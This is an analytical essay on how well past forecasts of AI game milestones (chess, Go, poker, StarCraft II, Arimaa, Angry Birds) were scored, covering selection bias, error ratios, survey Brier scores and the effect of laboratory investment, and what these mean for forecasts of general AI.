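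Lists of forecasts also tend to omit those about events that haven't happened yet, which distorts any comparison between games and general AI. Suppose that in 2010 experts predicted that AI would beat each of ten games in ten years. It beat five in 2015 and will beat the other five in 2035. Someone who lists the beaten games in 2026 will find only five forecasts, all of which gave dates that were too late, with an error ratio of 0.5. The five missing forecasts will have a ratio of 2.5. The geometric mean of all ten is about 1.1, so the experts' dates were slightly too early overall, but the list suggests they were too late.

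For general AI, the distortion is in the opposite direction. Until general AI arrives, the only forecasts that can be shown to be wrong are those that named a year now past, and all of those were too early, however good the forecasters were. A comparison between beaten games and general AI could therefore show caution about games and over-optimism about general AI even if the same people forecast both with equal skill.

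### A sample from three circles

The best-known collection of general AI forecasts shows how the search method can shape a list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned two people to gather public predictions, and they found 95. AI Impacts cut these to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries, statements that were not about general AI, some data that seemed biased, and repeat predictions made by the same person within ten years.

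Muehlhauser sorted the 65 by where they came from, and 46 of them, or about 70%, belonged to three narrow groups:

| Group | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| Futurists who formed a close circle in the 1990s, many of them on two mailing lists | 18 |
| People whom Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist writer, interviewed in 2011–2012 | 23 |
| Everyone else | 19 |

Muehlhauser's page gives 29 for the last group, but the total of 65 leaves room for only 19.

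The searchers looked in places that were easy for them to search. Kruel's interviewees were varied and included a Fields medallist and a historian, but most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. One of MIRI's founders also belonged to the circle of 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser thinks that people with connections in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he came across several qualifying ones that were missing from the collection. The collection contains only three individual forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, all derived from trends in computing power, so it can hardly show what AI researchers believed during those two decades.

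The sample of 65 is small as well as narrow. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites an AI Impacts count of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI made by 2018. The sample is about 5% of that count, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the count includes survey responses.

### Rules for including a forecast

Anyone compiling a list can reduce these problems by writing down the rules before looking at how the forecasts turned out. Four are essential:

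1. **Dated.** The source gives the date of the forecast and a year, a range of years or a probability by some deadline.
2. **Attributable.** A named person or a defined group made the forecast, in a source from before the outcome. Later recollections, such as Levy's account of his 2035 date for Go, belong on a separate list.
3. **Resolvable.** The wording settles what would count as the event, or the compiler chooses a reading and records it before scoring.
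4. **Found by a search that ignores the outcome.** The compiler fixes the places to search in advance and keeps every forecast there that meets the other rules, including accurate ones and those about events still pending.

The third rule matters more than one might expect. In the 1993 newsgroup discussion, Don Wedding predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. Kasparov lost a game to Deep Blue in 1996 and a match in 1997, so Wedding was right about the game and 23 years too late about the match. After that match, Crocker (1997) argued in *Re* that Simon and Newell's prediction was still unfulfilled, because Deep Blue's team had tuned it to beat Kasparov and it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds for a world championship. Forecasts of general AI can be much vaguer. *2025 in ai predictions* quotes Anthropic as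 expecting systems in late 2026 or early 2027 that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually. It includes the objection that this sounds like a forecast of prize-winning discoveries but may cover only tasks that a laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks.

The fourth rule excludes most of the famous cases unless the search would have found them anyway. The 2012 vote fails this rule because someone noticed the recording and found the result amusing, and it would fail the second and third rules too. AI Impacts departed from the fourth rule by adding predictions its staff already knew about. The 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, which Asterisk describes, does much better because Katja Grace asked a whole group of experts the same kinds of questions before anyone knew the answers.

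The 1989 chess survey also comes close to meeting the rules. Levy and Newborn asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at that year's world computer chess championship in Edmonton when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. Hyatt, who took part, later said that the question implied a match. Phelps and Whitley's discussion gives five of the answers by name. The actual wait was eight years, so the error ratios are easy to calculate:

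| Forecaster | Answer | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 1994 | 1.60 |
| Larry Kaufman | 1995 | 1.33 |
| Robert Hyatt | 2000 | 0.73 |
| David Levy | 2014 | 0.32 |
| David Cahlander | Never | None, but too late |

A writer can quote Hsu and Kaufman, whose geometric mean is 1.46, and report that experts predicted the milestone too soon, or quote Hyatt and Levy, whose geometric mean is 0.48, and report that experts predicted it too late. The writer could defend either choice, since Hsu was building the machine that would eventually win and Levy had studied computer chess for two decades.

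Whitley reads the full survey's median as about 2000, which is about three years too late and gives an error ratio of 0.73. The mean was 2005, but it covers only people who named a year. Leaving out answers like Cahlander's makes the group look less pessimistic than it was. The median can include them because "never" ranks after every date.

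## Scoring the forecasts by method and by game

To correct forecasts of general AI for past errors, we need to know whether those errors depended on the forecasting method or on the game. If people who guessed missed badly while people who extended a measured trend came close, the right correction would depend on how a forecaster reached a date. If everybody misjudged Go whatever method they used, the correction would depend on whether general AI resembles Go.

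The forecasts below use four methods. *Intuition* means that a person named a date without showing a calculation. *Trend extrapolation* means extending a measured series, such as playing strength by year, until it reaches the target level. A *survey* asks a chosen group the same question, and a *crowd* forecast pools the answers of anyone who chooses to take part.

Most of the entries are familiar by now, but a few are new. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) is a poll on a Go forum. A member started it after the program Zen had reached the grade of 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server, and asked how long a program would need to reach a consistent 7 dan. Nick Bostrom extended a trend in the strength of Go programs in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The poker and StarCraft II forecasts come from the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in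 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

Three examples show the arithmetic:

- In 1957 Simon gave a computer ten years to become chess champion. It took 40, so the error ratio is 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0.
- In May 2014 Coulom gave Go ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, about 1.8 years later, so the ratio is 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.18.
- In 2011 Yamashita's trend gave superhuman Go four years. It took about five, so the ratio is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25.

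| Forecaster | Year | Method | Game | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | Intuition | Chess | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| Specialists at a tournament, commonest answer | 1982 | Survey | Chess | 18 | 15 | 0.83 |
| Levy | 1986 | Trend extrapolation | Chess | 8 | 11 | 1.4 |
| 43 computer scientists and players, median | 1989 | Survey | Chess | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
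| Hyatt | 1993 | Intuition | Chess | 22 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Hut | 1997 | Intuition | Go | 100 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Intuition | Go | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Trend extrapolation | Go | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Go forum, median vote | 2012 | Crowd | Go (7 dan online) | Under 2 | At least 3.8 | At least 1.9 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Intuition | Go | 10 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Trend extrapolation | Go | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
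| Bowling | 2015 | Intuition | Go | At most 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| AI researchers, median | 2016 | Survey | Poker | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| AI researchers, median | 2016 | Survey | StarCraft II | 5 | At least 6.5 | At least 1.3 |

Some of these entries required a judgment. Hyatt gave a range from 2010 to 2020, and the table uses the middle. Hsu's answer comes from Levinovitz's paraphrase. The forum poll's wait ends in January 2016, when, according to Brundage, an experimental version of Zen held 7 dan only briefly. The wait for StarCraft II is counted up to February 2023, when no program had met the survey's condition. Bowling said it would take at most five years, and it took AlphaGo about one, so he was right, even though his ratio looks like a large error.

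The other Go waits end at the Lee Sedol match, and choosing a different match would change them. Counting to the Fan Hui match in October 2015 would make Coulom's ratio 0.14 and Yamashita's 1.0. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* notes that Ke Jie, whom AlphaGo beat in May 2017, was ranked top in the world at the time. Counting to that match gives Coulom 0.30 and Yamashita 1.5. Coulom's date is much too late whichever of the three matches is used.

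### What the table shows at first sight

To compare errors in both directions, one can invert every ratio below 1, so that 0.2 becomes 5, and take the geometric mean. By this measure, the six intuitive forecasts missed by a typical factor of 3.9 and the three extrapolations by 2.0. For the surveys and the crowd, the factor was at least 1.3. The difference between games is smaller, with a factor of 2.2 for chess and 2.9 for Go. But the direction of the errors differs by game. Without the inversion, the geometric mean is 0.90 for chess, which shows almost no tendency towards early or late dates, and 0.43 for Go, where the dates were mostly too late.

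Much of the gap between 3.9 and the other figures probably comes from which guesses people chose to repeat, rather than from the forecasting method. Simon, Hut and Coulom are in the table because people remember striking errors. A fairer test of intuition uses individuals who answered the same question on the same occasion. Newborn, Valvo, the Spracklens and Thompson all gave dates for chess in 1982 and missed by a typical factor of about 1.6. The four people named from the 1989 survey who gave a year missed by a factor of about 1.7. As far as anyone knows, most of these forecasters were guessing too.

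The group figures also benefit from taking a median, however each member thinks. Some members name a date too soon and others too late, and the median cancels part of these errors. Grace and colleagues gave the same reason for surveying a large group, since earlier research had found that pooled predictions can be much better than a random individual's.

### Two extrapolations of the same game

In 2011, Yamashita extrapolated the strength of Go programs and got a date of about 2015. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that amateur-level Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade. The two extrapolations were made only three years apart, but their dates differed by about nine years.

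This kind of extrapolation depends on which years the forecaster fits and where they place the world champion on the scale. At one dan a year, Bostrom's forecast of a decade implies that the champion was about ten grades above the programs of the time. A forecaster who put the champion six grades above them would have predicted 2020 from the same trend.

Forecasts depended on which years they extrapolated from, because progress was uneven. Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012, less than a year after programs reached 5 dan. Of the 27 people who voted in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 expected a consistent 7 dan within two years, which was a reasonable continuation of that pace. It took nearly four years for a program to hold the grade even briefly. Brundage describes a slowdown in the trend, followed by another burst of progress in the weeks before the AlphaGo announcement. He thought that if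 Yamashita had repeated his calculation a year earlier, the slowdown would probably have led him to revise his date, although the revision would have made a good forecast worse.

The measurements were poor as well. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, warns that the programs in its data ran on very different hardware, from laptops with two processor cores at an event in November 2014 to 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for AlphaGo in October 2015. The human opponents' grades came from national and online rating systems that differ considerably. David Fotland warned that the records from before programs played on the KGS Go server were even weaker evidence, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

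Brundage doubted that an extrapolation made in the years before AlphaGo would have put superhuman play ten years or more away, but Bostrom's put it almost that far away. They may have had different data in mind, but deciding to "use the trend" clearly doesn't determine what date a forecaster will reach.

The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage also made a different kind of extrapolation. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's playing strength with different numbers of graphics chips, at two seconds a move. He extended that relationship to roughly the equivalent of five minutes a move and got a rating close to Lee Sedol's. He concluded that AlphaGo had a very good chance of winning, and it won. Forecasters on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus put the chance at around 65%. Brundage's curve related strength to computing power instead of the date. He could draw it only because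 DeepMind had already built the program, so nobody outside the company could have done the same in 2014.

### The claim that models beat intuition

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, concluded that predictions based on models were better than those based solely on expert intuition. They counted simple trends as models, even when nobody understands what causes them. If they are right, Yamashita's success over Coulom is to be expected, and forecasts of general AI based on trends deserve more trust than those based on a researcher's intuition.

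They examined five famous cases. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which founded AI as a field. Its organisers hoped for significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in a single summer. Another was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research. Two more were philosophical arguments, one about whether machines can understand and one about the motives that advanced AI might acquire. The fifth, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, was the only one to offer a large set of dated predictions drawn from a model, in his case the exponential improvement of computers.

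Armstrong and colleagues split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of 531 judgments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", so the paper reports a 42% success rate. Another 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers could not classify the rest. A second group of volunteers, who did not use random order, found more failures. Kurzweil credited himself with 102 out of 108 predictions in one review and 127 out of 147 in another.

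Because Kurzweil's record was decent and his self-assessment was poor, the authors inferred that people should pay more attention to his model than to his judgment. But nobody asked other experts to guess about the same 172 statements, so there is no record of intuitive forecasts to compare with the 42%. The predictions also didn't come from the model alone. A trend in computing power does not determine how people will use computers, and the authors say Kurzweil relied heavily on his judgment for that.

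The other cases give the claim little support, because they show an outsider's judgment beating the experts' judgment. Dreyfus had no model and no background in AI, but he was largely right that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that decent chess computers were still a long way off. The Dartmouth organisers were the leading experts of their day and were badly wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues also drew on research about expert judgment in other fields. Experts do poorly when they get little feedback and when each problem is unique, and simple formulas have often outperformed them. That research is much stronger than the case studies, but its formulas apply to problems that recur, such as the assessment of patients. A forecaster can test such a formula on hundreds of cases, but can check a forecast of when a program will overtake the world champion at Go only once. Armstrong and colleagues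 limited the claim by distinguishing "grind", progress that comes from steady work and resources, from "insight", which needs new ideas. They thought a model of grind was more accurate only if there was a good case that grind would be enough.

The claim looks better established than it is because other work repeats it. Brundage's *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) listed it among the findings of the forecasting literature but cited only Armstrong and colleagues. A few months later Brundage wrote that "we already knew" that forecasts from models beat intuitive judgments, and that people should therefore not have taken gut feelings about Go very seriously. The scored table provides some independent support, since Levy in 1986 and Yamashita in 2011 both missed by a factor of less than 1.4, but Bostrom's extrapolation missed by about as much as Coulom's guess.

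### The 2016 survey

The 2016 survey was better designed for scoring than anything before it. Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% answered in May and June 2016. The survey covered 32 narrow tasks. Each respondent saw only four, but at least 24 people answered for each task.

Respondents also saw the questions in one of two forms, whose full wording appears in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Some had to say in how many years a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Others had to give the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Seven of the tasks amounted to playing a game well:

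| Task | Median wait for a 50% chance (years) | Median chance within ten years | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | Yes |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, from a video of the screen | 5 | 70% | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 5 | 40% | No |
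| Beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played | 8.5 | 10% | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | No |
| Play a random computer game as well as a novice after ten minutes | 10 | 25% | No |

The verdicts in the last column come from Levermore (2023), who scored the answers given in the first form. He scored them in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Because the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose, he allowed for that year and scored what respondents had expected within five and a half years. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability respondents had given. For StarCraft II they gave 50% at 5 years and 90% at 10, so he counted the forecast as 50%. The milestone had not been met, so the squared difference is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. For poker they gave 90% at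 5.5 years, and the milestone had been met, so the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.

The Brier score over all 32 tasks was 0.21. When Levermore multiplied every forecast wait by 1.5, the score worsened to about 0.27, and when he divided every wait by 1.5, it worsened to 0.29. Even changes by a factor of 1.2 made it worse. This is direct evidence against both arguments from the famous cases, because a general correction in either direction would have made the forecasts less accurate. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine successes, and he counted ten.

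It is less clear that the researchers knew which tasks would succeed. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, which suggests considerable skill, but he shuffled them only once. The average score over every possible shuffle of his rounded forecasts (24 of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%) is 0.27. Somebody who knew only that the researchers expected about nine successes, and so gave each task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the researchers' knowledge of particular tasks improved their score very little. The rounding may partly explain this, because it removed some of the detail in their forecasts.

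The forecast dates for games tended to be too early, more so than those in the survey as a whole. Four of the seven games had median dates inside Levermore's window, but only poker had been achieved. Most of the tasks achieved before their median dates involved language or code. The balance over the full list therefore came partly from opposite errors on different kinds of task, which supports the view that errors depend on the kind of task.

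The evidence on games is weak, however. Even if three independent forecasts of 50% are all well judged, all three will fail one time in eight. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft II question, and only some of them received the form that Levermore scored. Grace and colleagues combined both forms into a single distribution, which gave medians of 6 years for StarCraft II and 6.6 years for the 20-minute Atari task. Both medians fall outside the window, leaving only poker and Angry Birds inside it.

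The forecasts for the seven games have a Brier score of 0.11, which seems to contradict the claim that they expected the milestones too early. Levermore's rounding explains most of this. It lowers the probability of every task, which improves the games' score because most of their milestones had not been reached. Interpolating linearly between the stated probabilities instead gives Angry Birds an 80% chance by the cutoff and raises the games' Brier score to about 0.19.

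### Why the Go item was not a forecast of AlphaGo

The 2016 survey's Go task was to beat the best players after only a human amount of practice. The median forecast for this was 8.5 years, or 17.6 years in the combined version. These forecasts don't show that AI researchers had missed AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, which came two months before the survey opened. By the survey's estimate, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life, so the task allowed about a two-thousandth of the practice AlphaGo had used.

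The answers to the Go item also depended heavily on how the question was asked. People asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of 8.5. People asked for the chance within ten years gave 10%. If both groups had held the same opinion, the second answer would have been above 50%. Similarly, for the 20-minute Atari task, one group gave a 50% chance within five years and the other gave 40% within ten.

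### The ten-year mark

The ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026, so anyone can now score them after deciding which games AI had succeeded at by then. This calculation assumes that Levermore's verdicts of February 2023 still held in mid-2026, with poker as the only success. Any success between those dates would change the result.

The group that gave each game a chance of success within ten years has a Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Its seven squared differences range from 0.01 for Go to 0.81 for Angry Birds, and it expected between three and four successes. The other group gave four of the games a chance of 90% or more by the ten-year mark, and the other three 50% or more. With the same rounding, it expected about five successes and has a Brier score of 0.46. Both groups expected success too soon, but the form of the question nearly doubled the Brier score.

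With only seven games, the verdicts on a few borderline cases can make the same forecasters look good or bad. If programs had also met the conditions for StarCraft II and Angry Birds by mid-2026, the first group's score would fall from 0.27 to 0.10, which is very good. A judge who counted AlphaStar's 2019 result as success at StarCraft II would already get different scores.

### The repeat survey in 2022

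The writer Scott Alexander explained in Asterisk that the 2016 results impressed him until he compared them with a second survey. In the summer of 2022, Grace asked a new sample of researchers the same questions with the same wording. About 740 answered, including 45 who had also taken part in 2016.

This time nine tasks came earlier than the median forecast, and none came on time or late. Eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. Alexander's three judges agreed that Pluribus met the World Series of Poker condition in 2019, but the 2022 median for that task was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. Alexander checked this with five tasks that the judges thought ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had put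 them between four and ten years away.

Researchers also did poorly at predicting the order in which tasks would be achieved, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected a task and how soon it was achieved.

Alexander suspected that respondents pick a sensible-sounding number of years, such as five to ten for a fairly hard problem, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If so, the 2016 group was accurate because AI happened to achieve the medium-hard tasks about six years later. Over the six years between the surveys, the median date for a task became three years later, which is halfway between the six-year shift expected if respondents always gave the same number and the zero shift expected if they kept to the same date.

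The figures fit his suspicion better for the seven games than for the whole list. The forecast dates moved back 8 years for poker, 7.5 for Go, 6 for the random game and for the 20-minute Atari task, 5 for StarCraft II, 4 for Angry Birds and 1 for all Atari games. The median is six years, the full length of the interval. Some of this was reasonable, because anyone who learned that StarCraft II was still unsolved after its forecast date should have moved the date back, but nobody had a good reason to move the date for poker.

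The objection makes the 2016 score a poor guide to how the next survey will score, though it doesn't make the 2016 score wrong. The two surveys used the same method to ask the same kind of expert about the same tasks, but the dates were about right in one and much too late in the other. Crowds with more practice at forecasting have done somewhat better on AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 56 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, in which the forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on past frequencies, though by a smaller margin than on questions in general.

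### Method, game and date vary together

The scored table cannot separate the effect of the forecasting method from the effect of the game. It has three extrapolations, one for chess and two for Go. The crowd forecast is about Go, and the only forecasts for poker and StarCraft II come from one survey. The earliest forecast, from 1957, is an intuition because there were hardly any past results to extrapolate from. Differences in expertise also confound the comparison. Hut was an astrophysicist and Bostrom a philosopher, while Coulom and Hyatt wrote leading programs.

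Comparing forecasts within one game or by one person removes some of these differences. For chess, Levy's 1986 trend predicted 8 years when the actual time was 11, and the 1989 survey predicted 11 when it was 8. These errors are proportionally equal, in opposite directions. Levy's 1986 trend was much more accurate than his answer of 2014 in the 1989 survey, which had a ratio of 0.32. That seems to favor trends, but Hyatt's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.18 between 1989 and 1993, even though he was forecasting the same game and had not switched to a trend. Hsu's forecast was too early for chess, with a ratio of 1.6, and almost exactly right for Go, though he apparently relied on judgment both times.

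The date of the forecast may matter more than any of these. Simon in 1957, Valvo in 1982 and McCarthy in 1989 all gave chess about ten years, and their ratios are 4.0, 1.5 and 0.8. Hsu in 2007 and Coulom in 2014 both gave Go about ten years, and their ratios are 0.90 and 0.18. Within each game, the ratios differ only because the event was closer each time. Forecasters of general AI show a similar habit. Of the 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and colleagues analysed, over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts and non-experts shared the pattern.

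A person who said "ten years" about chess every year would have had a ratio of 4.0 in 1957, 1.0 in 1987 and 0.1 in 1996. The 1957 forecast could be cited as proof that experts expect AI too soon, and the 1996 forecast as proof that they expect it too late. Nobody yet knows which of those years 2026 resembles for general AI.

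## Allowing for who was working on the game

The date of a game milestone depends on how long it takes for a team with enough skill and computing power to start working on the game, and how long that team then needs. A forecaster can estimate the second period well and still be wrong by many years because of the first.

Suppose a strong team would need two years to beat the best humans at some game, and there is a 10% chance each year that such a team starts. The chance that nobody has started after *t* years is 0.9^*t*, which falls to one half when

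*t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

Adding the two years of work puts the median date about 8.6 years away. If a team starts tomorrow, it succeeds at the same game in two years, although the game is no easier.

A forecaster who knew these figures and answered "8.6 years" would have made no mistake. But if a team started the next day, the error ratio would be 2 ÷ 8.6 = 0.23, almost as bad as Coulom's 0.18 for Go. There is also a 12% chance that nobody would start for twenty years, which would make the ratio at least 22 ÷ 8.6, or about 2.6. One large miss is therefore weak evidence that anyone misjudged the game. A forecast that reflected these figures would also have to be very wide, with a 10% chance of success within three years and a 10% chance that success would take nearly 24 years or longer.

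The median depends heavily on the chance of a start:

| Yearly chance that a strong team starts | Median wait if the work takes 2 years | Median wait if the work takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.5 years | 17.5 years |
| 10% | 8.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 20% | 5.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 50% | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |

In the original example, doubling the work required adds two years to the median, while halving the chance that someone starts work on the game adds almost seven. So for a neglected game, a forecast can depend more on a guess about what companies will do than on a judgment of the game's difficulty, and experts on the game may have no special insight into companies.

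### Go before and after DeepMind

Most Go programs before AlphaGo came from one or a few people. Brundage put DeepMind's team at 15 to 20, compared with one or two on Facebook's program, darkforest. He also compared the machines, counting CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and GPUs, the graphics chips that suit neural networks:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Go programs, largest cluster he found | About 36 | None reported |
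| Facebook's program, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, single-machine version in DeepMind's main comparison | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

The smallest version of AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest experimental Zen. DeepMind's published comparison showed a large lead over those programs because it used the version with eight GPUs. Between the smallest and largest versions, added hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, taking it from amateur to professional strength. A difference of 800 Elo points means that the stronger side should score about 99%.

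These figures suggest that the published ratings of Go programs in 2014 measured what small teams could do with small machines. Brundage thought forecasters should have expected programs to beat the trend in those ratings somewhat if anyone put much more effort, data and hardware into the problem. He was less sure whether AlphaGo beat a trend adjusted for those inputs, because hardly anyone had tried to model one.

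The comparison can't show how much the large team contributed apart from its machines. Even the one-GPU version used neural networks developed by the whole team, including members such as David Silver and Aja Huang, who already knew computer Go well. DeepMind had also assembled a large set of human games from the KGS server to train the networks. A fairer test, which Brundage suggested, would have been to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. Those programs might have gained much less from the cluster than AlphaGo did.

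The game-AI experts at the gathering Brundage mentions had agreed that a large company could speed up progress in Go. This was close to a *conditional forecast*, one that holds only if something else happens, but they apparently gave no date and no probability that a company would make the effort. Brundage described the gathering after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so his account may make the experts seem more foresighted than a record from the time would.

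Coulom and Bowling gave dates without saying how much effort they assumed would go into Go. Coulom may have meant that people like himself would need ten years, and Bowling may have allowed for a large company working on it. If so, they could have agreed entirely about how difficult the game was.

### Chess, poker and games without a large laboratory

In chess, forecasters could watch the strong team at work. Hsu and his colleagues built Deep Thought at Carnegie Mellon University, and it had already beaten a grandmaster when IBM hired Hsu in 1989. IBM's project took another eight years to beat Kasparov with Deep Blue, which contained 480 custom chess chips. Brundage considered AlphaGo's team closer in scale to Deep Blue's than to any earlier team in computer Go.

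The first wait was therefore over, or nearly over, when Levy and Newborn surveyed the specialists in Edmonton in 1989. That may be one reason the specialists' median forecast was wrong by only about three years. When Simon made his forecast in 1957, a whole industry had to grow before anybody could build such a machine, so his first wait was much longer and harder to predict.

Poker shows that a team's strength depends on more than its money. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed Libratus at Carnegie Mellon with the help of a supercomputer. They then built Pluribus with Facebook. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports that computing Pluribus's basic strategy would have cost about $150 at cloud prices. During play, Pluribus ran on two CPUs, while Libratus had used 100. The scarce resource was knowledge of how to solve games with hidden information, so a forecaster would have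 done better to watch for that knowledge than to wait for a company to build a huge poker computer.

Programs beat the top human players at the board game Arimaa with no sign that a large laboratory had worked on it. The computer engineer Omar Syed invented the game in 2002, after Kasparov's defeat. He offered $10,000 for a program that could beat the top human player before 2020 (Syed 2015). The challenge was open to companies, and its organisers wrote on the Arimaa website that they were confident humans would keep the lead "for years to come". According to an early press release on Emediawire, more than 20 AI enthusiasts were working on programs, and the best program came from David Fotland, who also wrote Go software.

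David Wu entered his program, Sharp, in 2008 and refined it for seven years. Wu reported in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that it beat three strong players in April 2015, by a total of seven games to two. He told Harvard's engineering school that he had been lucky, because one of his experiments that year led to a huge improvement. The challenge had lasted twelve years when one person won it, five years before the deadline.

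The simple model needs a change to allow for cases like this. Suppose small teams would beat the game in ten years without help, while a strong team would still need two years and has a 10% chance of starting each year. The small teams will get there first if no strong team starts in the first eight years, which has a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. The median stays at 8.6 years, but the long tail disappears because the wait can't exceed ten years. A forecaster should therefore worry about the long tail only if the existing small teams aren't making progress.

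Researchers working on Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, were making little progress. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave a program an even chance of beating the best humans at new levels within about four years. At a competition in 2017, 44 of the 45 people who played against the four best programs beat all four, according to *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (2018). *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the contest's website as reporting that no program came close to good human players and that no program based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals.

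The researchers may have underestimated how hard the game was, or they may have been right about what a leading laboratory could do, but none tried. The competition results cover only the programs that people entered. Bridge presents the same problem. The Spectator's *Bridge* (2017) recalls that the player Zia Mahmood offered a £1 million bet that computers would never beat his team, then withdrew it four years later because programs were improving so fast. Programs had still not reached world class in 2017, but without a record of who was working on them, we can't attribute the delay to the difficulty of bridge.

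### Whether companies enter because success is near

The two waits are related. A company is more likely to take up a game when its researchers think they can win soon, so money arrives partly because the problem has become easier. If DeepMind started on Go because the game had become winnable, then Coulom's mistake was partly about how hard Go was. Someone who understood how near success was might also have foreseen that a company would attempt it.

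A company's decision to work on a game can be strong evidence that the game is close to being beaten. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of all unbeaten games are "near" and need two years of serious work, while the other half are "far" and need fifteen. Each year, a company has a 20% chance of starting on any given near game and a 2% chance of starting on any given far one. When a company announces a project, the chance that its game is near is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. An observer would be right to expect an early win, mostly because the company chose that game.

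There is evidence for this in Go. Brundage suggested that better hardware, neural networks and search methods may have made the AlphaGo project sensible only at about the time it happened. He thought a superhuman program using the same algorithms would probably have been impossible ten or twenty years earlier. Other groups benefited from the same advances. Facebook's program gained two or three dan in a few months, and the experimental version of Zen also improved, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. DeepMind's money cannot explain their progress in the weeks and months before the announcement.

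But the hardware figures show that money mattered too. Better methods had brought several programs to strong amateur level or a little beyond, and the smallest AlphaGo was not far ahead of them. Running AlphaGo on DeepMind's cluster closed the remaining gap to top professionals in one step. Everyone's Go programs probably improved around 2015 because the problem was tractable, but without DeepMind's investment, the first win against a world-class professional would probably have come a few years later than March 2016.

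Putting off serious work on a game may also delay the result by less time than the work was put off. If computers and methods keep improving in the meantime, the team that eventually starts will have less to do. Suppose a project would take six years if it started today, and each year of delay removes half a year of work. If it started four years from now, it would take four years and finish in year eight, only two years later than if it had started today.

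Forecasters of general AI also use investment as a signal. Sarma and colleagues describe capital investment as informed bets by people who stand to lose money, and count it among the inputs with real predictive value. This is sensible, but investors can be wrong together, and some are betting on useful products that fall well short of general AI. A forecaster who moves a date earlier because research looks promising, and then moves it earlier again because companies are investing in that research, has counted part of the evidence twice.

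### What "feasible" meant in the 2016 survey

The 2016 survey was meant to exclude the first wait. It asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, even if none chose to. Respondents therefore had to estimate when the second wait would fall below a year.

This wording suited the machine-learning researchers who answered, because they could estimate how much work a task needed without guessing which companies would take an interest. But Levermore found the answers hard to score, because a task that nobody has done may still have been feasible, and laboratories may have succeeded without publishing. He counted only public results, which he considered conservative, and settled on ten successes, with a 90% range of 7 to 15.

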